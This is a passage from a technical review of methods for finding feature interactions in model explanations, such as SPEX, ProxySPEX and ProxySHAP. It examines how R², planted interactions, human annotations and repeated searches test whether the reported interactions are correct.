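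Much of the noise comes from rare masks. The Shapley interaction of a pair gives a large weight to the mask that keeps only those two features. With 100 features, each draw has a one in 500,000 chance of producing that mask. Most samples therefore miss it, and those that include it give it far too much influence.

Thies and colleagues advise using the correction mainly when n is below 30. For larger inputs, they recommend it only if the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1), which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 for medium-sized inputs. That condition may be too lenient for trios, because they found that correcting trios did harm beyond 30 features even with large budgets, although n^(k−1) is only 961 for trios among 31 features.

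The threshold of 30 may not carry over to language models. It comes from tabular datasets, where the models with more than 25 features were themselves tree ensembles, which boosted trees can imitate unusually well. However, there is some evidence from CLIP, a neural network. On inputs with about 60 to 72 image patches and words, the correction made the computation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

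ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate their errors. Trees that fit the outputs on these masks exactly leave no errors to correct, even if they predict outputs on new masks badly. Splitting the masks into two groups would avoid this, but Thies and colleagues got worse results that way, presumably because each step then had less data. The variance bound doesn't strictly apply when both steps use the same masks.

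#### Masks and tree settings

Like SPEX, ProxySPEX uses masks that keep about half of the features. ProxySHAP samples masks so that every number of kept features is equally likely, so with 100 features about a tenth of its masks keep more than 90. Its trees therefore train on some inputs that resemble the full prompt.

This choice is less suitable for Banzhaf interactions, which average over masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2. For a pair among 100 features, the variance bound for the correction is about 5.7 times higher with ProxySHAP's masks than with ProxySPEX's.

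The tree settings matter too. By default, ProxySHAP uses 100 trees of depth six with a learning rate of 0.3. Thies and colleagues found that 2,000 trees of depth three with a learning rate of 0.05 worked better for small budgets and for inputs with over 1,000 features. Deeper trees became useful as the number of queries grew.

They also tried replacing the trees with a linear formula that lists every set up to the chosen order. The formula was sometimes more accurate, but it has the same problem with long lists as the other regressions.

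### Reusing one fit for many inputs

All the methods so far need new queries for every prompt. Gorji and colleagues avoid this for models whose inputs are fixed yes-or-no features. They first represent the whole model with a small number of Fourier coefficients, exactly for a tree ensemble and approximately for a black box. A closed-form formula then turns the coefficients into SHAP values for any input, so the slow step of computing the coefficients happens only once.

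The same idea works for biological sequences, where each position has a fixed meaning. *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (2025) applies it to models of guide RNA efficacy, DNA repair and protein fitness. The idea doesn't transfer easily to prompts, because the seventh word of one prompt has nothing to do with the seventh word of another.

These methods work only if small coefficients can be dropped safely. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that the resulting error in the SHAP values is bounded in terms of the root-mean-square difference between the full and the shortened function. But one feature's SHAP value can have a large error even when this difference is small. Suppose the shortened function leaves out 200 three-feature coefficients of +0.01, all involving the same feature. The root-mean-square difference is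 only 0.14, but that feature's SHAP value changes by 2 × 200 × 0.01/3 ≈ 1.3.

### The shapiq package

Most of these methods are available in shapiq, an open-source Python package that Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) presented as an extension of the SHAP software. It includes SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and permutation sampling. For small inputs, it can also compute 18 indices and related scores exactly. Later versions added SPEX and ProxySPEX.

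The user supplies a query budget and a function that takes an array of masks and returns one number for each. The user doesn't have to tell the package whether the features are words, attention heads or training examples. According to the shapiq documentation, ProxySPEX uses automatically tuned boosted trees from the LightGBM library by default, and users can substitute another regression model.

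Muschalik and colleagues also provide precomputed outputs for every mask of many test problems with up to 16 features. An experimenter can use these to check a method against exact scores before running any queries. Computing the full transform of a real prompt split into 12 chunks is a better check, because it uses the network and replacement method of the actual experiment.

### Choosing a method

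The main considerations are the number of features, the compute each query takes, the expected order of the interactions, and whether they are hierarchical. If the last two are unknown, the 12-chunk experiment gives a first indication of both. The ranges in this table are rough, and the query counts in the middle rows are starting points that may not be enough.

| Features | Cost of a query | Expected interactions | Needs hierarchy? | Method | Queries |
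|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 | low or moderate | any order | no | all masks, exact scores | at most 16,384 |
| 15–30 | moderate | pairs, perhaps trios | no for KernelSHAP-IQ, partly for ProxySHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, or ProxySHAP with correction | a few thousand |
| 30–100 | moderate | mostly pairs | no | LASSO with every pair listed | 1,330–5,300 for 100 features |
| 30–300 | high | up to about five features | yes | ProxySPEX, or ProxySHAP without correction | 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) |
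| 100–1,000 | low, with many queries in parallel | up to about five features | no | SPEX | 31,000–43,000 |
| Any number | high, with nearly exact outputs | few features, no cancellation | no | adaptive Möbius search | proportional to Kt·log(n/t) |
| Any number | high, with a yes-or-no outcome | one large AND | no | delta debugging | depends on the size of the AND |

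## Testing predictions on unseen masks

A surrogate usually predicts the network's output better on the masks used to build it than on new ones. For example, an unpenalised regression with 5,051 candidate terms can match the outputs on 5,000 masks exactly and still be useless on new ones. The standard check is therefore to query the network on new masks and compute R² on those.

### Computing R²

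The experimenter draws new random masks, usually keeping each feature with probability 1/2, and compares the network's outputs f with the surrogate's predictions f̂:

R² = 1 − (sum of (f − f̂)²)/(sum of (f − average f)²).

Suppose four test masks give outputs of 2, 0, 1 and −1, and the surrogate predicts 1.8, 0.1, 1.2 and −0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.18. The average output is 0.5 and the squared deviations from it add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 0.18/5 ≈ 0.96.

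Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks per input for SPEX, and Butler and colleagues used 1,000 for ProxySPEX. If the errors are roughly normal, an R² of 0.9 measured on 1,000 masks has a standard error of about 0.006, which is precise enough for most purposes. When the recorded output is noisy, as with sampled answers, even a perfect surrogate can't reach an R² of 1. If noise makes up 10% of the variance, the highest R² it can reach is 0.9.

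Some papers don't subtract the average of f in the denominator, dividing by the sum of f² instead. Kang and colleagues define R² this way in their 2024 paper on the Möbius transform. They note that it equals the usual R² when f averages zero, and that they generally define f so that it does. Thies and colleagues also use this uncentred version for CLIP. The difference can be large when the average isn't zero. If we add 10 to the four outputs above and always predict the new average, 10.5, the usual R² is 0 but the uncentred one is 1 − 5/446 ≈ 0.99. Uncentred scores can therefore be compared with each other on the same inputs, but not with the R² values in other papers.

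### What an R² of 0.9 leaves out

On uniform random masks, R² has a direct link to the Fourier coefficients. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficient errors, and the variance of f is likewise the sum of its squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. Therefore

1 − R² = (sum of squared coefficient errors)/(variance of f).

At an R² of 0.9, the squared errors in the coefficients add up to 10% of the variance. (The SPEX preprint omits a factor of 2^n from the identity behind this, but the factor cancels in R².) Butler and colleagues conclude that high faithfulness implies accurate coefficients. This is true of the coefficients' total error, but it doesn't show how that error is distributed among them.

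If f has a standard deviation of 1, the missing 10% of the variance could consist of 1,000 individually negligible coefficients of 0.01, or of a single coefficient of 0.32. If that single coefficient belongs to a pair, the pair's Banzhaf interaction is about 1.3 standard deviations, and the explanation omits what may be the most important interaction in the prompt.

An AND of more features can have an even stronger effect without lowering R² much. A surrogate that misses an AND of five features loses 10% of the variance if the AND's effect is 1.8 standard deviations. For an AND of ten features, the effect would have to be about ten standard deviations to cause the same loss. A ten-feature AND is active in only one random mask in 1,024, so there is a 38% chance that none of 1,000 test masks would activate it, in which case missing it would not lower R² at all.

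### SPEX compared with regressions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the features were sentences. For DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, the features were words. All methods used the same number of masks on each input, from about 16,000 for the shortest inputs to 43,000 for the longest.

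For long inputs, SPEX was compared only with methods that give each feature a single score. The best of these methods left some of the variation unexplained, and the last column of the table shows what fraction of it SPEX captured. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, this fraction is (0.87 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 62%.

| Task | Features | R² of SPEX | Best single-feature R² | Gain marked on the paper's chart | Share of the remainder captured |
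|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 62% |
| | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 51% |
| | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 37% |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 31% |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 29% |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 30% |
| | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 42% |
| | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 7% |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 13% |
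| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 21% |

For film reviews, the gains marked on the chart are 0.02 to 0.03 smaller than the differences between the R² values in the same paper, but this discrepancy is too small to matter. SPEX is clearly better than single-feature scores in every row. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, however, it explains less than half of the variation, and hardly more than a formula without interactions does.

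The single-feature baseline is fair because its Banzhaf scores come from a regression on uniform random masks, the same kind used in the test. A comparison with SHAP would have made SPEX look much better, since SHAP's R² was −17.31 on the longest reviews.

For shorter inputs, Kang and colleagues could also run regressions that list every set up to a given order (Faith-Banzhaf):

| Task | Features | SPEX | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to trios | Up to sets of four |
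|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |

On film reviews of 16 to 31 words, a regression that listed trios did slightly better than SPEX, although Kang and colleagues write that SPEX uniformly outperforms all baselines on film reviews. On HotpotQA, the regression also beat SPEX, using trios for inputs of 16 to 31 sentences and pairs for inputs of 32 to 63. Where pairs were the largest sets the regression could list, they accounted for most or all of the improvement over single features. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, they accounted for 0.22 of the 0.25 improvement.

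This makes the gains on longer inputs harder to interpret. They show that interactions help, but an ordinary regression on pairs might have achieved much of the same gain. For 127 words, that regression has 8,129 terms, far fewer than the 31,488 masks that SPEX used, so it should have been possible to run. Kang and colleagues mention that a LASSO on parity functions typically predicts better than the Faith-Banzhaf regressions, but their tables don't include the LASSO.

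### ProxySPEX and the number of queries

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a single-feature LASSO on four tasks:

| Task | Inputs | Features | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Llama, 3 or 8 billion parameters |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Llama, 3 or 8 billion parameters |
| Captioned images | 50 | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP |

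The preprint is inconsistent about which Llama models it used. For HotpotQA, the main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For DROP, the main text names Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the appendix says the model was the same as for HotpotQA. Anyone reproducing these results would first need to check the code to find out which model produced them.

Each method got 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n·log₂(n) masks. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. Its lead grew with the number of masks, because LASSO stopped improving once it had estimated the single-feature effects well. For film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries.

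SPEX did poorly at the smaller budgets, while Kang and colleagues found that it often beat single-feature and pairwise formulas even at their smallest setting. These results may not conflict, because Kang and colleagues' inputs had only 16 to 63 features and their smallest setting used 1,344 masks for texts of 16 to 31 words. That is about 12 times n·log₂(n) for a 24-word text and more than Butler and colleagues ever allowed.

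ProxySPEX used ten times fewer queries than SPEX but ran only about 3 times faster for DistilBERT and 5 times faster for CLIP, because fitting boosted trees takes longer than decoding. If SPEX spends nearly all of its time on queries, these speedups imply that tree fitting took about 70% of ProxySPEX's time with DistilBERT and half with CLIP. The speedup should approach ten times for large language models, because each query takes much longer but the trees take no longer to fit.

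Butler and colleagues left out methods that list every interaction, although listing pairs would have been possible on their shorter inputs. With 85 features there are 3,656 terms up to pairs, fewer than the roughly 4,360 masks in the largest budget. As with SPEX, we therefore don't know how much of the lead over LASSO a method that lists pairs would have matched.

Thies and colleagues explained CLIP on captioned images with about 60 to 72 features, using ProxySHAP, ProxySPEX and a regression with pairwise terms. They used 100 to 10,000 queries per image. ProxySHAP predicted better than the regression when there were few queries, and it needed far fewer queries than ProxySPEX. Boosted trees therefore seem to have an advantage over listing pairs when queries are limited, but this evidence is indirect, and the test used only 30 images and the uncentred R².

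### ProxySHAP on 54 datasets

In most of their experiments, Thies and colleagues compared estimated interaction scores with exact ones instead of testing predictions. Their relative error is the sum of squared errors in the scores divided by the sum of squared true scores, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than setting every score to zero.

Relative error on pairwise Banzhaf scores is a stricter test of interactions than R². Suppose single features account for 95% of the variance of f and pairs for the other 5%. A surrogate with perfect single-feature terms and no pairs has an R² of 0.95, but its relative error on the pairwise scores is 1.

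The benchmark covers tables, images, text, molecules and artificial functions, with 30 explained inputs for most datasets. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. It did worse in some cases:

- KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairwise Shapley interactions on several datasets with 33 to 36 features when it had enough queries.
- A linear formula with listed interactions sometimes beat the boosted trees, for example on pairwise Banzhaf interactions in a crime dataset with 101 features.

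The results for larger inputs provide little evidence about neural networks, because the model being explained was a tree ensemble for all of the larger tables, which make up 24 of the 54 datasets. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that ProxySHAP also did well on the other models. But the only neural networks they tested with more than 25 features were CLIP and a network that classifies molecules.

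The comparison with ProxySPEX isn't quite like for like either. Thies and colleagues gave both methods the same trees, fitted with default settings, whereas Butler and colleagues recommend tuning them. ProxySPEX also kept only the largest Fourier coefficients, enough to make up 95% of the sum of the trees' squared coefficients. Dropping the rest hardly affects predictions, but it can remove many small interactions that count toward the relative error. When the researchers kept more coefficients, ProxySPEX's scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's.

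Thies and colleagues also measured running time. ProxySHAP was faster than ProxySPEX when they assumed that queries took no time, but the difference became less noticeable as they raised the time per query to 100 milliseconds.

### Removing the most influential features

A different test is to use the surrogate to choose r features, remove them from the full prompt, and see how much the network's output changes. The score is

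|f(all) − f(all but the chosen r)|/|f(all)|.

A good surrogate should find removals with large effects. There are 621 million ways to remove seven features from 64, too many to try them all. Removing the features with the largest single-feature scores can be a poor choice, as with Shapley's gloves or when features are redundant.

Suppose sentences A and B both state the answer to a question, so that either one adds 1 to the output and the second copy adds nothing. Sentence C adds 0.6. The output for the full prompt is 1.6. The single-feature scores are 0.5 each for A and B and 0.6 for C, so someone using them to choose two sentences to remove would pick C and one copy, which lowers the output to 1. Removing both copies would lower it to 0.6.

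The integer program that Butler and colleagues use to find the best removal, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, works as follows:

1. Convert the surrogate to Möbius form. Here it is A + B − AB + 0.6C, where each letter is 1 if the prompt keeps that sentence and 0 otherwise.
2. Replace the product AB with a new variable y, which is also 0 or 1. The formula becomes A + B − y + 0.6C, which has no products.
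3. Add constraints that make y behave like the product. The constraints y ≤ A and y ≤ B stop y from being 1 unless the prompt keeps both sentences. The constraint A + B ≤ 1 + y forces y to be 1 if it does.
4. Fix the number of sentences to keep, which is A + B + C = 1 in this case.
5. Ask a solver for the smallest value and, separately, for the largest. Use whichever is further from the surrogate's prediction for the full prompt.

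The smallest value is 0.6, with C kept and both copies removed. A larger interaction needs a variable for each of its subsets, so a set of five features adds at most 31 variables. With a few hundred low-order coefficients, the program remains small, and Butler and colleagues found that solving it took negligible time compared with the queries.

Kang and colleagues removed three to seven features from inputs that had 32 to 127 features. SPEX did about as well as pairwise methods on film reviews of 32 to 63 words, and better than all competitors on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of that length. It beat the single-feature methods on longer inputs. Butler and colleagues used 8·n·log₂(n) masks and found that the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than those LASSO chose. SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews; it had too few masks for the other tasks.

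The size of the effects matters too. On film reviews, removing a few words often changed the logit by more than its original size, enough to reverse the verdict if the change is towards zero. In the SPEX experiments, the average change was at most about 1.4% on DROP and 0.7% on HotpotQA. The differences between methods on those tasks are therefore fractions of a percent of the recorded output and have little practical importance.

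The score also doesn't distinguish increases in the output from decreases, so a removal that the surrogate predicted would lower the output counts as a success even if it raises the output. And the score divides by the original output, so prompts whose output is close to zero can dominate the average. Reporting the predicted and actual change for each prompt, in the original units, would avoid both problems.

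*Insertion and deletion curves* extend this test to the whole range between the full and the empty input. The experimenter deletes features one at a time in order of importance, then adds them to an empty input in the same order. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the area between the curves is large. Thies and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing time, ProxySHAP without its correction did better on this measure than ProxySPEX and the pairwise regression on 200 captioned images.

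### Testing closer to the full prompt

Removal tests are useful partly because uniform masks are far from the prompt being explained and rarely activate large interactions. The table shows how often a mask keeps every feature of an AND for each way of drawing masks.

| Masks | AND of two | AND of five | AND of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep each feature with probability 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| every number of kept features equally likely | 33% | 17% | 9% |
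| keep each feature with probability 0.9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |

Suppose each of 100 words adds 0.2 to the output, and ten of them add another 3 when all ten are present. A surrogate that captures each word's individual effect but misses this interaction has an R² of 0.99 on uniform masks. On masks that keep each word with 90% probability, its R² is −0.11, which is worse than always guessing the average. For the full prompt, it predicts 20 when the true output is 23.

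The choice of masks also affects which method scores best. A test on uniform masks suits SPEX and the Banzhaf regression better than LIME and SHAP, which weight masks differently. In the SPEX tests, this made little difference for LIME, whose R² was usually within 0.02 of the Banzhaf regression's. A comparison on masks that keep 90% of the features could still give a different ranking, especially for surrogates with interactions.

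It would be sensible to report R² separately for masks that keep 50% and 90% of the features, along with the surrogate's error on the full prompt. R² should come with the typical error in the output's own units, because outputs usually vary less among masks that keep most of the prompt, so the same error gives a lower R². The formula linking R² to Fourier coefficients applies only to the uniform (50%) masks, because parity functions are not orthogonal under the others.

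### Averages over prompts

The published R² values are averages over inputs, so they can hide failures on individual inputs. If 19 surrogates have an R² of 0.95 and one has −1.05, the average is 0.85, the same as if all 20 had 0.85. The surrogate with the negative R² predicts the network's outputs on the test masks less accurately than their mean would.

A few bad cases can also make a method look much worse than it usually is. For film reviews of 16 to 31 words, Kang and colleagues report an average R² of −710.85 for third-order Shapley-Taylor scores. Because R² has no lower limit, one or two reviews could account for most of that figure. The median and the share of prompts below some minimum, such as 0.8, would be more informative. An explanation of a single prompt should be judged only by the R² for that prompt.

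### Replications and newer models

Thies and colleagues, none of whom worked on the original ProxySPEX paper, compared ProxySPEX with other methods. Their results support the general approach of fitting boosted trees and extracting interactions from them. They did not test SPEX, so the comparison doesn't replicate the original paper's main result, that ProxySPEX needs one-tenth as many queries as SPEX.

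The networks in all these comparisons are also small by the standards of late 2026. The largest language model with a reported R² has at most 8 billion parameters, and the question-answering tasks required answers of only a few words. A stronger model might make f harder to approximate by combining more parts of a prompt, or it might make f easier to approximate by ignoring irrelevant text more reliably.

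Anyone explaining a newer model should measure R² on that model instead of relying on published figures. Testing 1,000 masks that keep half of the features and 1,000 that keep 90% takes 200 seconds at ten queries a second. Fitting a single-feature LASSO and a regression on pairs to the surrogate's training masks requires no further queries, and comparing their R² with the surrogate's shows whether the more complicated search was worthwhile.

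## Checking that the interactions are the right ones

A surrogate can predict well and still contain the wrong sets of interacting features. Suppose an AND of five words accounts for 5% of the variance of f, and the surrogate contains an AND of only four of them. The smaller AND captures nearly half of that 5%, so R² is 0.97 instead of 1, and the missing word is easy to overlook. False sets can lower R² even less. If f has a standard deviation of 1, a spurious Fourier coefficient of 0.05 for a set of five features lowers R² by only 0.0025, but the corresponding Banzhaf interaction is 1.6 standard deviations, which could put the set at the top of the list of interactions.

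These errors hardly matter for prediction alone, but anyone who wants to repair a prompt or explain why a model failed needs evidence that the sets of interacting features are the right ones.

### Planting known interactions

The most direct evidence comes from functions whose interactions the experimenter chose. Butler and colleagues drew ten random sets of five features and built two functions from them. In the first, only the ten sets have nonzero Fourier coefficients, each a random number between −1 and 1. In the second, every subset of each set also has one, for a total of up to 311 coefficients. They then fitted boosted trees, random forests, small neural networks and a single-feature LASSO to random masks.

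Boosted trees predicted the second function far better than the other models, but they did poorly on the first, which has no hierarchy. Random forests average separate trees instead of fitting each tree to the errors of the earlier ones, so they have trouble learning a sum of several interactions.

Butler and colleagues knew which sets were planted but scored the models by R², so the results don't show how many of those sets each model would have identified. The hierarchical function also depends on interactions much more than real networks seem to. Single features account for about 16% of its variance, whereas single-feature formulas reached an R² of about 0.6 on long film reviews.

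Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, scored the sets using F1, which combines the share of reported sets that are correct with the share of true sets that the method reports. If the true set is age, sex, weight and height, a method that reports age, sex and weight scores 0. They therefore also computed F1 for pairs of features, which distinguishes a near miss like this from a complete failure. All three reported pairs are correct, but there are six true ones, so the pairwise score is 0.67.

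On functions with planted interactions and up to ten features, iSHAP beat a method that scores every subset of features. But iSHAP puts each feature in exactly one group, and the planted interactions had the same structure. Interactions in language often overlap, since "never" can belong to both "never fails" and "never fails to impress". A test with planted interactions is informative only if they overlap in the way the real ones might.

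Planting an interaction in the training data is also a weaker check than planting it in the function being explained, because it doesn't guarantee that we know what the trained model does. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested k-SII, a version of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the prediction, on functions of eight features. When the method queried the functions directly, the top-ranked pairs were always the true ones. Oh then trained random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks on noisy samples from the same functions, and 94% to 95% of the top-ranked pairs were correct. Some of the remaining pairs may also be correct, because a trained model can learn an interaction that the original function doesn't have.

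*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using models built by hand. In one of them, a yes-or-no switch sets the weight on another input. If the weight is 1 for "no" and 3 for "yes", an input of 2 gives an output of 6 when the switch is set to "yes". Removing the switch lowers the output to 2, and removing the other input, or both, lowers it to 0, so the interaction is 6 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 4. The benchmark supplies one correct score per feature, but anyone can calculate the interaction from the model's rule.

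These models are much simpler than a language model. An experimenter can get closer to the real problem by planting an interaction in the outputs already recorded:

1. Choose five features at random and a size d.
2. Add d to the output of every mask that keeps all five.
3. Rerun the search and see whether it reports the set.
4. Repeat with a few dozen other sets and several values of d.

Adding a known interaction to the network's recorded outputs takes no new queries, and the search has to find it among all the network's own weak interactions. Repeating this with effects of different sizes gives the smallest effect that the search finds, say, 90% of the time. Adding parities, which have no lower-order effects, shows how well the search would work without hierarchy.

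A similar check measures false positives by shuffling the outputs among the masks. This removes every real effect, so any interaction the search then finds is spurious. If it still finds 50, the threshold is too low.

### Comparing with human labels

HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets in the SPEX experiments, comes with human annotations of the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used them to define Recovery@10. For each of the ten strongest interactions, take the share of its sentences that the annotators marked, then average the ten shares. With a list of only three interactions and marked sentences 3, 17 and 40, the calculation looks like this:

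| Interaction | Marked sentences in it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 17 | 3, 17 | 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 5 and 9 | none | 0 |
| Average | | 1/2 |

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap scores for sets of up to three sentences, since no question needed more than three. SPEX had the highest recovery at every query budget, leading by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 queries, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504. It was already close to its best result at the smallest budget.

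All the rates were low, at roughly 30% or less. For comparison, a random list would score about 12% on a text of 24 sentences with three marked. If the annotators marked only two sentences, even the best possible list of ten sets would score 77%, because only three different sets consist entirely of marked sentences.

SPEX was run with these budgets on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences. At the largest budget, Faith-Banzhaf regression with three-sentence interactions predicted the model's output slightly better than SPEX, but SPEX agreed better with the human annotations. Either the regression picked out worse sets of sentences despite its better predictions, or the annotations are a poor guide to what the model used.

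The second possibility is serious because a model need not use the sentences that people would. For the earlier question about which day a magazine comes out, a model might have memorized the answer in training, or it might pick the only weekday mentioned in the text. A correct explanation would then leave out the article about the actor and lose points for it. Conversely, a program that picks sentences sharing words with the question could score well without ever querying the model, so it would make a useful baseline.

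Two extra queries per question would make the labels more trustworthy. One keeps only the marked sentences, and the other removes only those. If the model answers correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second, the marked sentences are enough for the answer and the model needs at least some of them. Restricting the comparison to such questions would exclude most of those the model answers from memory or by guessing.

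In the 128-sentence example, SPEX ranked the three marked sentences first among all 341,376 possible trios, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But this is one example the researchers chose to show, so the average recovery rates are a better guide to what a user should expect.

### Changing the input in a new way

A real interaction should predict the effect of prompt edits that were not part of the search. The best-known example is the altered trolley problem, in which GPT-4o mini wrongly called "You should not pull the lever" false 92.1% of the time.

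The table sets out the synonym test of SPEX's four-word interaction from the 2026 post by Butler and colleagues, along with one case that they don't report:

| Words replaced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| none | 92.1% |
| both uses of "trolley" | little change |
| "pulling" and "lever" | not reported |
| all four | near zero |

This is more convincing than a high R², because the edited prompts are fluent English and contain no placeholders.

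However, the result doesn't establish the four-word interaction. An AND of four words disappears when any one of them is removed, so replacing both uses of "trolley" should have been enough to eliminate it. Perhaps "tram" is so close in meaning that the model still recognises the famous dilemma. Perhaps the words are partly redundant, and any one of them is enough for the model to recognise it. Or "pulling" and "lever" may account for the whole effect, in which case "trolley" doesn't belong in the set. The missing row of the table would help decide between these explanations.

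A complete test would replace every subset of the four words, which makes 16 versions of the prompt. With 100 runs of each, this takes 1,600 queries, or under three minutes at ten queries a second. Several controls would strengthen it further:

- Replace four other words, such as "runaway", "people", "track" and "direction", and repeat this with many different choices. If the error rate also falls, the model may simply be sensitive to unfamiliar wording.
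- Use several synonyms for each word, in case one of them happens to matter.
- Add a version in which the trolley is heading towards the people and the side track is empty, so that the correct answer is "False". If the model now answers "True" to both versions, the synonyms have changed its preferred answer without making it read the problem more carefully.
- State exactly which words changed. "Lever" appears twice in the story and once more in the question.

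The post doesn't give the number of runs in the synonym test. Even 20 runs per version would clearly show a fall from 92% to almost nothing, but they could miss a difference of several percentage points where the post reports "little change".

Kang and colleagues also gave the problem to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. The error rate was similar, but SPEX found interactions among different words, including one among "you haven't yet", from the final sentence about not having stretched, and one between "trolley" and the prompt's first word, "A". Deleting the final sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. That increase is too large to be chance if the second figure also comes from about 1,000 runs, but the model still failed about four times out of five. The edit also removed 15 words to test an interaction among three, so it is weak evidence about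 those three in particular.

The difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that an explanation of one applies to the other. Both explanations could still be right, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

### Repeating the search

A real interaction should also turn up when someone repeats the search. Rerunning the fitting program on the same masks with a new random seed tests only the fitting step. Drawing new masks also tests whether the sample was large enough. Using a different replacement for removed features changes f itself, so a disagreement may mean that the two functions really have different interactions.

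A simple plan is to run four searches, using two sets of masks with each of two replacements for the masked features. For 100 features and ProxySPEX's largest budget, this takes about 21,000 queries, or 35 minutes at ten queries a second. SPEX would need three and a half hours. If the lists of interactions agree when only the masks change but not when the replacement does, collecting more masks won't resolve the disagreement.

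To measure agreement, the experimenter needs a rule for when two lists contain the same interaction. Lou and colleagues compared different language models and counted two interactions as the same only if they had the same set of words and the same sign. The Jaccard index is then the number of shared interactions divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of ten that share six have an index of 6/14 = 0.43. This is far above chance, since two random lists of ten pairs among 100 features would almost never share even one.

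Whether repeated runs appear to agree can depend on the measure used to compare them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines repeated runs of single-feature SHAP on a neural network for tabular data. When it compares the runs by the distance between their scores, almost none differ by more than a baseline amount. When it compares the three top-ranked features instead, 24% to 49% of comparisons exceed the baseline, depending on the dataset. On one credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs 43% of the time.

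Rankings can change between searches when several features have nearly equal scores, which is even more likely with interactions because there are so many of them. Suppose two Fourier coefficients are 0.11 and 0.10, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.014, as with 5,300 masks. The smaller one will rank above the larger one in about 30% of searches. Reporting how often each set appears across searches is therefore better than relying on its exact rank.

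There is little direct evidence on how stable interaction scores are. Oh repeated k-SII ten times on a random forest, each time drawing a new sample of the data that supplies the replacement values. The scores of the true pairs varied by about 31% of their average. The rankings of all 28 pairs had a Kendall correlation of 0.77, so two repeats agreed on which of two pairs ranked higher about 88% of the time. Only two of the 28 pairs truly interacted, so much of the disagreement may be about the order of pairs that don't matter. This evidence comes from small tabular problems, and searches through long prompts could be less stable.

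A stable method isn't necessarily accurate. Oh also tested a method that reads interaction scores directly from a tree model. It gave the same answer every time, but it was slightly less precise than k-SII at finding the planted pairs in random forests (91% against 94%). If boosted trees always miss a parity, repeating the runs won't reveal the error.

Repeats are still useful for correcting exaggerated scores. A search selects the largest of many noisy estimates, and these tend to be too large. For a pair, the experimenter can correct this by drawing 50 new random masks for the other features and querying all four ways of keeping or removing the two under each mask, which takes 200 queries. The average of the 50 discrete derivatives estimates the Banzhaf interaction without this bias, because the experimenter chose the pair before drawing the new masks. If the derivative has a standard deviation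 of 1 across masks, the standard error of the average is 0.14.

### Whether people can use the explanation

A correct list of interactions may still be of little use. Both SPEX papers acknowledge that people find interactions hard to read. Xu and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts whether a hospitalised Covid-19 patient will survive. One method produced 2,516 coefficients for a single patient. Age and hypertension together raised the predicted chance of survival by 7.8 percentage points, but the combination of age, hypertension, diabetes and race lowered it by 9. iSHAP reduced the explanation to six groups, one of which combined age, hypertension and diabetes. That is much easier to read, but the researchers didn't test it on people.

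*FINCH* (2025) included a user study of a tool that displays interactions as charts. All the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning, and they quickly understood how the tool selects subsets of the data. The hardest part was the display of interaction effects, which everyone struggled with and only three eventually felt they understood.

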